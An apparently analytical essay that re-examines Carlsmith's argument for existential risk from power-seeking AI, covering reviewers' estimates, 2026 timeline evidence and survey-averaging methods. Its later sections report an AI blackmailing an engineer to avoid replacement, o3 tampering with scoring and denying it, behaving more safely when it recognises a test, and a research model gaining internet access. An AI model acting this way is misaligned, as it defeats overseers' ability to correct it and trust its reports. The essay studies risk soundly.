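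Open Philanthropy told reviewers that some of the claims were "imprecisely operationalized". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) warned that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, and thought the overall probability of humanity losing power was less ambiguous. If he is right, the differences between reviewers' overall estimates are more reliable than the differences on each premise. For example, a reviewer who reads "high-impact failures" narrowly will give that premise a low probability and may compensate with a high one for disempowerment, which might explain Anonymous 1's 10% and 90%.

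### How far the first two premises have come true

Most of the reviewers wrote when timelines and incentives were questions about a fairly distant future. As of December 2026, there is much more evidence about both.

For the timelines premise, Carlsmith defined advanced capability broadly enough to include systems that might not be very threatening by themselves. But he required that such a system be able to automate the relevant tasks more or less fully, which is a stronger condition than occasionally outperforming the best humans.

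Mathematics has come closest to meeting it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares recent forecasts with events. He reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in September 2026. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected this in about 2054. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

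Progress in software has also been fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. In May 2026 it found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters surveyed that spring had expected the record to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, so the model had nearly matched their forecast with more than seven months left.

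In 2021, Carlsmith wrote that the output of a language model like GPT-3 needn't reveal whether it was planning. It is much easier to argue that coding agents plan. They break a job into steps, try something, check the result and change course, which fits his test of behaving enough like a human planner to support similar predictions. Strategic awareness is harder to judge. A current model can explain quite well what would happen if someone gave it more computing power or tried to switch it off, but Carlsmith's definition also requires the system to use that knowledge when it makes its own plans.

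The premise is close to being true, and may already be true on a generous reading. A strict reader could object that no AI system yet carries out all of scientific research or engineering without people. Todd notes that there have been no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. But the premise would fail only if AI still fell short in 2070, more than four decades from now. In 2021 Carlsmith said that going below 10% seemed "weirdly confident". Wallace's figure was exactly 10%, which now looks far too low.

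Current forecasts support this, though they use different milestones. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100, and if it does, expects it in 2050. The middle half of the conditional forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. Combining the two medians gives about a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%). That is close to Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems by 2070, but the panel's standard is much harder to meet. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation and caps the cost at five times that of human labour, whereas an APS system needs to be powerful in only one set of skills. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

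Two of Carlsmith's reviewers now publish regular forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
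| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's last date is 2070, which is also Carlsmith's deadline. His review gave APS systems a 65% chance by then, and he now gives an Automated Coder about 90%. The comparison is rough, because an AI can be an excellent programmer without being strategically aware. These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the absence of a government slowdown as an example. That assumption is less of a problem for Carlsmith's first premise than it sounds, because the premise is about whether people could build APS systems, and a country that forbids them may still be able to build them.

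Forecasts of this kind move in both directions. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a number of public forecasters, and all of those who revised their dates between January and April moved them earlier, after a year in which most revisions had moved them later. These shifts of a year or two matter a lot to anyone planning for the next decade, but have very little effect on a premise that allows until 2070.

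The evidence on incentives is even stronger. Carlsmith listed several reasons for doubt in 2021. Translating languages or classifying proteins didn't seem to need planning, specialised systems might be cheaper, and worries about safety or about the moral status of AI might push developers towards other designs. He also noted that the AI systems of the time lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which he thought might indicate the kinds of system that would matter most to the economy.

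That evidence now supports the opposite conclusion. AI companies build agents and compete to sell them, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Estimates of how much these agents speed up programming vary widely. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because enthusiasts were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of four times, which is probably too high. But customers are certainly paying. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had already reached $100 billion in July.

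That figure includes revenue from chatbots and other products, so it doesn't measure demand for planning alone. Few customers set out to buy strategic awareness, but the premise can hold without such demand if the most efficient way to get a useful agent is to start from a general model that knows a great deal about the world. Most of his 20% doubt came from the possibility that collections of narrow tools would do nearly all the valuable work, which has become hard to believe.

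### The disagreement that remains

If the first two premises are nearly settled, we can set both to 100% to isolate the effect of the other four. These new calculations keep the original numbers for those four.

| Estimator | Original product total | Timelines and incentives at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 81% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 23% |
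| Wallace | 1.7% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters, final medians | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Carlsmith's total nearly doubles, to about 10%. Using 95% for each of the two premises, which may be more sensible, would give 8.9%. Wallace's estimate changes most. It starts well below Carlsmith's and ends at twice Carlsmith's new total, because almost all of Wallace's optimism was about timelines. The superforecasters' estimate barely changes, since they had already given these premises 80% and 90%.

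Settling the two premises brings the estimators only a little closer together. Among the original nine, the ratio of the highest total to the lowest falls from 108 to 37. The variance of the log totals falls by 38%.

The three late premises, which concern what happens after misalignment, now account for 69% of the remaining variance, more than twice the 31% from alignment difficulty. Disempowerment contributes 30%, high-impact failures 26% and catastrophe 13%, so disempowerment and alignment difficulty are still nearly tied individually. Because covariances are additive, treating the three late premises as a single step would give the same 69%.

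That figure depends on the sample too. Adding Thorstad lowers it to 47%, and removing Garfinkel raises it to 84%. Adding Soares leaves it at about 69%.

The calculation also unrealistically holds everyone's other answers fixed. Each reviewer judged alignment difficulty on the assumption that APS systems would be feasible at some point before 2070, so learning that they are arriving in the 2020s could change that judgment. Carlsmith went no higher than 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and much of that time may not be available. If having less time raised his estimate from 40% to 60%, his total in the table would be 14.8% instead of 9.9%.

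The reviews fit this pattern. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, who expected the longest wait of the nine, gave alignment difficulty 40% and 15%. The three most confident about timelines, Anonymous 1, Kokotajlo and Levinstein, gave it 80%, 75% and 65%. A general tendency towards optimism or pessimism could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the reviewers were thinking about the time available. Aschenbrenner did say he was counting on years of experience with simpler systems.

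If Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel had both adopted Levinstein's 65% for alignment difficulty on learning how soon such systems were coming, their totals would have risen to 4.2% and 7.3%. The late premises would then account for about 93% of the remaining variance, because the nine estimators would no longer differ much on anything else. This is only an illustration, since neither has said he would make such a change, and Garfinkel mainly doubted whether training produces power-seeking at all.

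An early arrival of APS systems would also affect the later premises. If the first ones appear by 2030, a trillion-dollar failure could happen and grow at any point in the forty years before the 2070 deadline. Carlsmith wrote that his numbers were specific to 2070 and would be higher for later dates, or if one assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist. He also noted that timelines affect how much we can learn about future risks from present-day systems. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, they will probably resemble the ones people use now, and experiments on current models become better evidence about alignment difficulty than anything the reviewers had.

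## How uncertainty about each premise affects the total

Carlsmith and his reviewers mostly gave a single number for each premise, although few of them would have insisted on 40% rather than 30%. Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that allowing for this uncertainty makes catastrophe look much less likely. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, based on a survey of people whose own overall estimates averaged 23%. Most of that difference comes from the choice of average, but the survey is useful evidence about which premises people disagree about.

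### The survey

Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone had built artificial general intelligence, and they set no deadline. To separate misuse from loss of control, Bates also added the premise that nobody deliberately orders the system to do something catastrophic.

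| Premise, given all earlier ones | All respondents | Experts | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | −5% |
| Alignment difficulty | 72.8% | 75.6% | 8% |
| No deliberate misuse | 62.5% | 69.3% | 23% |
| The system gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 2% |
| Disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% | 62% |
| Catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 10% |
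| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% | 100% |

The last column is a new calculation that applies the log contribution to Bates's averages. Disempowerment accounts for 62% of the gap between the experts and the whole group, about the same as its share of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. On the other premises, except misuse, the two columns differ by at most four percentage points.

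Bates concluded that non-experts think humanity has a roughly even chance of containing a misbehaving system, while experts put the chance at about one in four. Trying to persuade non-experts that alignment is hard would achieve little, because they already agree. The experts' greater pessimism is only weak evidence that they are right because, as Bates pointed out, people who find AI worrying are the most likely to spend years studying it.

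### Mixing the answers at random

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. A computer randomly picks one respondent's answer on incentives, then one on alignment difficulty, probably from someone else, and so on through all six premises. It multiplies the six numbers to get one synthetic forecast, and repeats this 5,000 times.

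About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. Their simple mean was about 9.7%. Bates's 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability. This is calculated by turning each probability into odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplying all 5,000 together, taking the 5,000th root and turning the result back into a probability. Very small probabilities lower this average much more than they lower the simple mean. The simple mean of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 3%.

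The essay attributes the difference between the 1.6% and the 18.7% in the table to uncertainty, which exaggerates its effect. Bates had also used the geometric mean of the odds to average the answers on each premise. This raised the numbers, because answers close to 100% pull that mean up just as answers close to 0% pull it down. For example, answers of 50%, 90% and 99% have a simple mean of 80%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 91%. When Bates later multiplied the simple means of the six premises instead, the product was also about 9.7%. The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% therefore comes from the change in averaging method, not from multiplying uncertain numbers.

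The 1.6% also depends heavily on the most optimistic answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Merging the six premises into four made extremely low totals rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean.

To find out which premises mattered most, Bates compared "safe" simulated worlds, where the total risk was below 3%, with "dangerous" ones, where it was above 35%. Answers on incentives were similar in both. Answers of 20% or less on alignment difficulty were common in safe worlds and almost absent from dangerous ones. Deliberate misuse and disempowerment best separated the two kinds of world. Since misuse isn't a loss of control, Bates judged disempowerment the most informative premise about uncontrolled AI. Elsewhere the essay describes alignment difficulty as the most informative, but the detailed comparison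 favours disempowerment.

This finding follows partly from the method. When a computer draws each answer separately, the premise with the widest spread of answers usually explains more of the variation in the total than any other premise. Disempowerment had the widest spread, and was the only premise whose answers still differed by a factor of ten after Bates removed the extremes. The simulation therefore shows what these 42 people disagreed about most, which may not be what will decide the outcome.

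### Why the median falls while the mean holds

An example with two premises shows how uncertainty lowers the typical total. If each premise has a probability of exactly 50%, the total is 25%. Suppose instead that the correct probability for each premise is equally likely to be low or high, independently of the other. There are then four equally likely totals.

| Possible numbers for each premise | The four totals | Median | Mean |
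|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 25% every time | 25% | 25% |
| 30% or 70% | 9%, 21%, 21%, 49% | 21% | 25% |
| 10% or 90% | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 9% | 25% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01%, 1%, 1%, 98% | 1% | 25% |

The median falls because the total is high only when both numbers are high, which happens in one case out of four.

The mean holds because that one high total is large enough to balance the three low ones. For any two uncertain quantities x and y:

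E(xy) = E(x) × E(y) + Cov(x, y)

Here E stands for the mean and Cov for the covariance. If the two numbers are unrelated, their covariance is zero, and the mean of their product depends only on their separate means, not on how widely each number is spread around its mean.

With six premises, the median and the mean differ much more. If each premise is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the mean total is 1.6%, the same as if all six were exactly 50%, but the median is only 0.07%. More than half of the mean comes from the 1-in-64 case where all six premises are 90% and the total is 53%.

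### Which average to use

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* demonstrates this with an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling software Analytica. Users can widen the uncertainty around all six of his probabilities. With no uncertainty, the total is 5%. As the uncertainty grows, the median total drops to about 0.75%, but the mean falls only very slightly. This small fall occurs because the model holds the median of each premise fixed, rather than its mean.

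*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion, since being less sure of one's beliefs can't make the world safer. Anyone deciding what to do about the risk needs its mean. A commenter in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* gave an example where using the wrong average leads to a bad decision. You win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. If you gain $80 by winning and lose $20 by losing, the bet is worth taking at that mean, because it is above the break-even chance of 20%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance below 10%, so someone who relied on it would refuse the bet.

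In the study of alien civilisations, Sandberg and his co-authors estimated the chance that there are none, and greater uncertainty about the factors involved raises that chance. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, yet there is a 50% chance that humanity is alone. With AI, by contrast, the quantity of interest is the probability of catastrophe itself, and averaging over the uncertainty gives it directly.

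The illusion also reverses if the steps are conditions for survival, as in Soares's list of things that have to go right. Suppose humanity survives only if two conditions hold, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of holding. The median chance of survival is 9%, so the median chance of catastrophe is 91%, although the mean is 75%. Greater uncertainty then seems to increase the risk. This apparent change depends on how someone draws up the list, so it is no reason for optimism or pessimism.

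Bates still had a weak preference for the geometric mean, but considered the spread of possible risks more important than any single average. This argument is more convincing than the 1.6% estimate. Bates compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells you that the chance is 50% if a particular electrician did the wiring and 1% if anyone else did. Your overall estimate may still be 10%, but you now have a good reason to find out who did the wiring.

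The same reasoning suggests which premises are most worth investigating. Suppose Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment was the average of two equally likely values, 10% and 70%. Learning which was right would change his total from 5.1% to either 1.3% or 9%. If his 80% for incentives was the average of 70% and 90%, also equally likely, learning the right value would change the total only to 4.5% or 5.8%.

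Knowing the spread is less useful if nobody knows what causes it. The commenter who described the bet imagined respondents split between almost 0% and almost 100% on alignment difficulty. They might disagree about a technical fact that nobody can change, or about whether careless developers will be able to build AGI, which governments could influence. Safety work looks much more worthwhile in the second case, but the simulation does not distinguish between the two.

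### When people are optimistic about everything

Drawing each answer separately also assumes that a person's answer on one premise is unrelated to their answers on the others. If the numbers in the two-premise example with 10% and 90% were always both low or both high, the total would be either 1% or 81%, and its mean would be 41% instead of 25%. The increase equals the covariance of the two numbers, 0.16. If one number were always high when the other was low, the total would always be 9%.

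Making the premises conditional doesn't solve this problem, because each person pictures a different world in which the earlier premises came true. Kokotajlo gave disempowerment 95% while picturing a world where developers and governments have been reckless. Combining his figure with Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty produces a forecast that matches neither person's view.

Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated, and later tested how much the correlation mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together. The table below compares these results with the earlier ones.

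| How to combine the survey's answers | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Average the overall estimates that respondents gave directly | 23.2% |
| Average each premise, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the simple mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers at random, then take the simple mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
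| Mix answers at random, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%, a change Bates thought tolerable in an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten. But it raises the simple mean from 9.7% to 17.3%, much closer to what respondents said when they gave one overall figure. A few missing answers may explain a little of the difference. Commenters defended the geometric mean as a way to pool the forecasts of equally well-informed people, which is a reasonable use. Even then, it makes more sense to pool forecasts that people actually hold than random mixtures of their answers.

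The estimates from Carlsmith's review show the same pattern. The mean total for Carlsmith and the eight reviewers in the main variance calculation is 11.8% when each person's answers are kept together. Mixing answers between people at random lowers it to 7.5%. Both figures are new calculations.

Some of this correlation may come from temperament, but some probably reflects real connections between the premises. For example, a system much more capable than its developers expected could be harder both to align and to stop. Random mixing removes such connections, which repeats one of the mistakes behind the multiple-stage fallacy. The Analytica model also treats the premises as independent, although according to its description they probably aren't.

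In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises "linear" models of AI risk on related grounds. Grossi argues that in a model where humanity's safeguards form successive layers, someone with no reason to favour one answer over another should assign disaster a higher probability than they might at first, because of how the layers relate to one another.

### Adding the order of events

Timing can also connect the premises, since a later catastrophe leaves more time to solve alignment. A second essay by Bates accounts for this by modeling which of three outcomes happens first: uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe, researchers completely solve alignment, or something else, such as a pandemic or a totalitarian world government, ruins humanity's prospects. The model fixes the probability of each step at its survey average and draws the dates at random from respondents' answers.

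Allowing for the chance that alignment is solved before a catastrophe would happen cut the estimated risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happened, in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, so a model that used only those medians would always have the solution arrive too late. The lower estimate also takes into account the roughly 20% of respondents who expected the solution first.

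Unlike the fall to 1.6%, this reduction is in the mean, so it would matter for decisions if the model were right. But much of the probability moved to other disasters, so humanity's overall prospects improved by less than a third of the original risk. The model assumes that a single breakthrough solves alignment completely and that time is the main thing researchers lack. Some respondents may already have allowed for future progress when they answered the questions about alignment and disempowerment, in which case the model counts that progress twice.

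In Bates's model, moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an uncontrolled catastrophe, because alignment researchers had much longer to work. Forecasters now expect advanced AI earlier than they did in 2022, so with current dates alignment research would probably reduce the risk less, unless solutions to alignment are also expected sooner by a similar amount.

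## Alignment difficulty and high-impact failures: what the evidence supports

After accounting for timelines and incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures explain 57% of the remaining variance among the nine estimators. These two premises are best treated together because both depend on whether people deploy misaligned systems. The alignment premise already includes deployment, and readers with the same beliefs can give very different probabilities if some of them overlook this.

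### A comparison between two difficulties

Premise 3 is true if safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying. The premise could be false even if alignment were extremely hard. If every misaligned system behaved so badly in the laboratory that nobody wanted it, developers would have to solve the problem or do without. By Carlsmith's analogy, if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time.

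Premise 3 can also be false while misaligned AI remains dangerous. If any reasonably careful company can align its systems, the premise fails, but a teenager who takes no precautions might still build a misaligned system. The six premises don't cover catastrophes of that kind.

Carlsmith's 40% reflects his uncertainty about how hard practical PS-alignment would be in absolute terms and how often an unsafe system would look attractive to deploy. He expected safe systems to be at least somewhat harder to build because safety is an extra requirement. Similarly, a plane that flies safely in all weather is harder to build than one that just flies, and a secure email program is harder to write than an insecure one. But he also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in advance, unless the system deceived its testers.

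A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. A reader thinks there is an 80% chance that safe systems will be very hard to build. If they are, she gives a 30% chance that unsafe systems will look worth deploying, and if they do look worth deploying, a 60% chance that they cause a trillion dollars of damage.

| Where she counts her doubt about deployment | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Both |
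|---|---|---|---|
| Under alignment difficulty, as the wording requires | 24% | 60% | 14% |
| Under high-impact failures | 80% | 18% | 14% |
| Under both | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| Under neither | 80% | 60% | 48% |

Counting the doubt under the wrong premise doesn't change her total, but counting it twice or leaving it out can change the total by a factor of eleven.

Some of the published numbers may reflect such differences in reading. Anonymous 1 gave 80% to alignment difficulty and 10% to high-impact failures, while Garfinkel gave 15% and 50%. The product of the two estimates is almost the same for both, at 8% and 7.5%. Between the superforecasters' two rounds, their median rose from 50% to 58% on alignment difficulty and fell from 30% to 25% on high-impact failures. The product stayed at about 15%, so the forecasters may have moved a doubt from one premise to the other without becoming more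 or less worried.

Carlsmith's own product for the two premises is 26%, less than twice the superforecasters'. The pair accounts for only 18% of the log gap between their totals. (All these products are new calculations.)

### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

In Carlsmith's account, the people in charge decide whether to deploy a system based on what they believe about it and what they stand to gain or lose. They may wrongly think it is safe, or know about the risk and accept it.

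People only want systems that are useful, which rules out the most obviously misaligned ones. GPT-3 contained much medical knowledge that users struggled to get at, because its developers had trained it to predict text rather than to help people. Accidents are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, and customers cancelled orders worth tens of billions more.

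Carlsmith worries about systems that pass this test. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people, which will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about being helpful, and would take power if that got them more food. At first they work in a secure laboratory. But candidates who refuse their help lose elections, and companies that refuse it fall behind, so people put the chimpanzees to work in more and more places. Eventually some of them are in a position to gain by taking power.

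Competition makes restraint harder because work on alignment takes time away from making a system more capable. A company with a close rival may therefore cut its safety work, and the rival may respond by cutting its own. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet regulation and legal liability have kept their safety standards from collapsing.

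With many developers, at least one is likely to be careless. Careless developers may advance faster because they spend less on safety, although careful ones often have more money and talent. The number of developers matters less if they all use similar methods, because their systems would then tend to be either all safe or all unsafe.

Deception can make an unsafe system look safe, and something like it can arise without any intelligence. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms multiplied, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Because selection favoured whatever passed the test, the organisms evolved to stop multiplying during it and start again afterwards. A strategically aware system could do the same deliberately, and Carlsmith notes that it is much easier to catch a child's lies than those of an adult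 far cleverer than oneself.

### Whether early failures lead to correction

Carlsmith's examples of warning shots, early failures that might prompt correction, include AI agents lying to people, breaking out of contained environments or getting unauthorised access to resources. He thought such behaviour "should make us sit up straight" and would be more useful the earlier it came.

He also gave reasons not to rely on it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies they would detect. More capable systems are better at predicting which attempts to deceive people will be caught, so warnings could become rarer even if alignment has not improved. Some developers may also understand the warnings and carry on anyway, especially if safer methods make their products slower or less capable.

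*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) is more pessimistic, again because of how governments responded to the coronavirus. Soares considers the replies that people misunderstand what AI would require of governments, and that governments respond better when more senior officials give sensible advice.

The historical evidence is mixed. Carlsmith points out that people have largely refrained from human cloning on ethical grounds, and that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons than has occurred. Restraint was easier in those cases than it would be with AI, since a company loses little business by not cloning people.

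### Why Anonymous 1 gave 10% and Lifland 90%

Anonymous 1 and Lifland gave similar probabilities for alignment difficulty (80% and 75%) but very different ones for high-impact failures (10% and 90%). *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* summarizes several reasons for Anonymous 1's low number besides the expected effect of warning shots. The reviewer thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. They also suggested that demand for machine learning might slow, and that developers might need better control over how AI makes decisions before they could make it more capable.

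That last point is really a reason to doubt premise 3, because it implies that the most capable systems would also be easier to align. Anonymous 1 may therefore have counted some of their doubt about alignment under high-impact failures.

Lifland's 90% follows from his argument that every developer has to hold back. He also thought people might deploy even systems that don't look attractive.

The number of developers can explain much of the difference between the two reviewers' estimates. The table shows how likely each developer would have to be to cause a high-impact failure for the overall chance to match each reviewer's estimate, assuming the developers' risks are equal and independent.

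| Number of developers | Risk per developer for 10% overall | Risk per developer for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5% | 54% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 11% |

With three developers, Lifland's number implies that each is more likely than not to cause a disaster. With twenty, it implies only a one-in-nine chance for each, while Anonymous 1 has to assume that every developer is remarkably cautious. The number of developers would matter less if they shared methods, because their risks would no longer be independent.

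Anonymous 1's argument about numbers has become somewhat weaker since then, because several companies now publish the weights (the learned values that determine a model's behaviour) of capable models, so many other people can run and modify them. The argument still partly holds because few organisations have the resources to build the most capable systems.

### What tests of AI models have found

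*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) draws on published research and interviews with six researchers, none of them sceptics. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system achieves the literal objective but not the intended one. For example, developers trained a healthcare screening system to predict costs as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic conditions.

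None of the known cases was catastrophic, and Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system. For specification gaming to cause large-scale harm, a system's faults would have to be subtle enough for people to deploy it in an important role, yet extreme once it was deployed. Premises 3 and 4 require roughly this combination.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks) describes a test involving a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It attempted to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement.

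Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, then tested 16 models from several companies and found that models from every company did harmful things of this kind in at least some scenarios. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it said it was being tested. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use.

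These findings should raise estimates of alignment difficulty only moderately. They show that current training can produce capable models that try to protect their position by harmful means. They also bear on the comparison in premise 3, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these results published alongside it, which shows that a model can have known faults and still be attractive to deploy. However, the premise is about inputs a system will actually receive, so a model that attempts blackmail only in staged situations could still be practically PS-aligned.

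The same findings can support either a sceptic or a pessimist about high-impact failures. A sceptic can say that testers found the problem early and made it public, which is how correction is supposed to start. A pessimist can reply that the company knew about the problem and released the model anyway. The difference between 55% and 7% supports the pessimist more, since it suggests that a model will look safer than it is in tests it recognises.

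METR found misbehaviour in more ordinary work. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring, and in under 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. The model disavowed such cheating when METR asked about it.

METR's finding is good evidence that a model can identify what people want and still do something else, so GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer is less reassuring than Thorstad took it to be. The finding should raise estimates of alignment difficulty a little. It has less bearing on high-impact failures, because cheating on a test is not an attempt to gain power, and developers whose customers pay for working software have a strong reason to fix the cheating.

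### Progress in training

Developers have also found ways to reduce such behaviour. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert action before it acted. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and this recognition made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

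Garfinkel would probably see this as support for his toy car example, in which negative feedback soon teaches a system to stay put. Carlsmith's reply still applies, because trainers may be rewarding good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning. On balance, the result should lower estimates of alignment difficulty, because a thirtyfold reduction is large and training might not have worked at all.

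If training easily removes visible misbehaviour, the effect on the estimate for high-impact failures is less obvious, because that premise assumes alignment is hard. If alignment is hard anyway (premise 3), the misbehaviour is probably hidden, and hidden faults are more likely to survive until deployment. Someone who began with Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 and 65% for high-impact failures might reasonably move to 30% and 70%. The chance that both premises are true would then fall from 26% to 21%, even though the estimate for high-impact failures had risen.

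No single alignment technique is likely to be enough. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that every technique can fail under some conditions, which is why safety researchers increasingly use several at once. This helps less if the techniques fail under the same conditions. If each of three techniques has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 10%, and the second and third techniques add no protection. A model that recognises when it is being tested could defeat several safeguards at once, because many depend on observing its behaviour.

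Sceptics and pessimists also look for different evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the questions most likely to change the sceptics' minds included demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while those most likely to change the pessimists' minds tended to concern alignment research. The blackmail tests are therefore closer to what would persuade the sceptics, although a sceptic can fairly object that nobody was harmed. Results like Schoen's should matter more to the pessimists.

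### How companies and governments responded in 2026

OpenAI has twice paused some of its work. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding them for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader second pause, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access.

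OpenAI then removed live internet access from its frontier training. It also began to require written, evidence-based safety arguments, and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before its release.

The September incident is only weak evidence about alignment difficulty. Estimates should go up if the model gained access because its objectives led it to look for a way out, but they should hardly change if somebody had configured the system badly. The incident also does not count towards premise 4 as Carlsmith wrote it, because that premise covers deployed systems and this model was still in research.

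The response matters more, because a leading company noticed a problem, stopped valuable work and changed its procedures before any reported harm to the public. This is the kind of correction that Anonymous 1 expected and Soares doubted, and it should lower estimates of high-impact failures somewhat. A pessimist would answer that the September pause lasted eleven days, came about a month after the company had announced the previous one, and restricted no one else. OpenAI has shown that it will accept a short delay, but giving up a product for years in response to a warning would be much harder.

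Governments have responded more slowly. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. The month before, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, the United States and China had agreed to talks on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither step stops a company from deploying anything, but both came before any disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island, earlier than Soares's argument would suggest. They justify a small reduction in the estimate for high-impact failures, and a larger one if binding rules follow.

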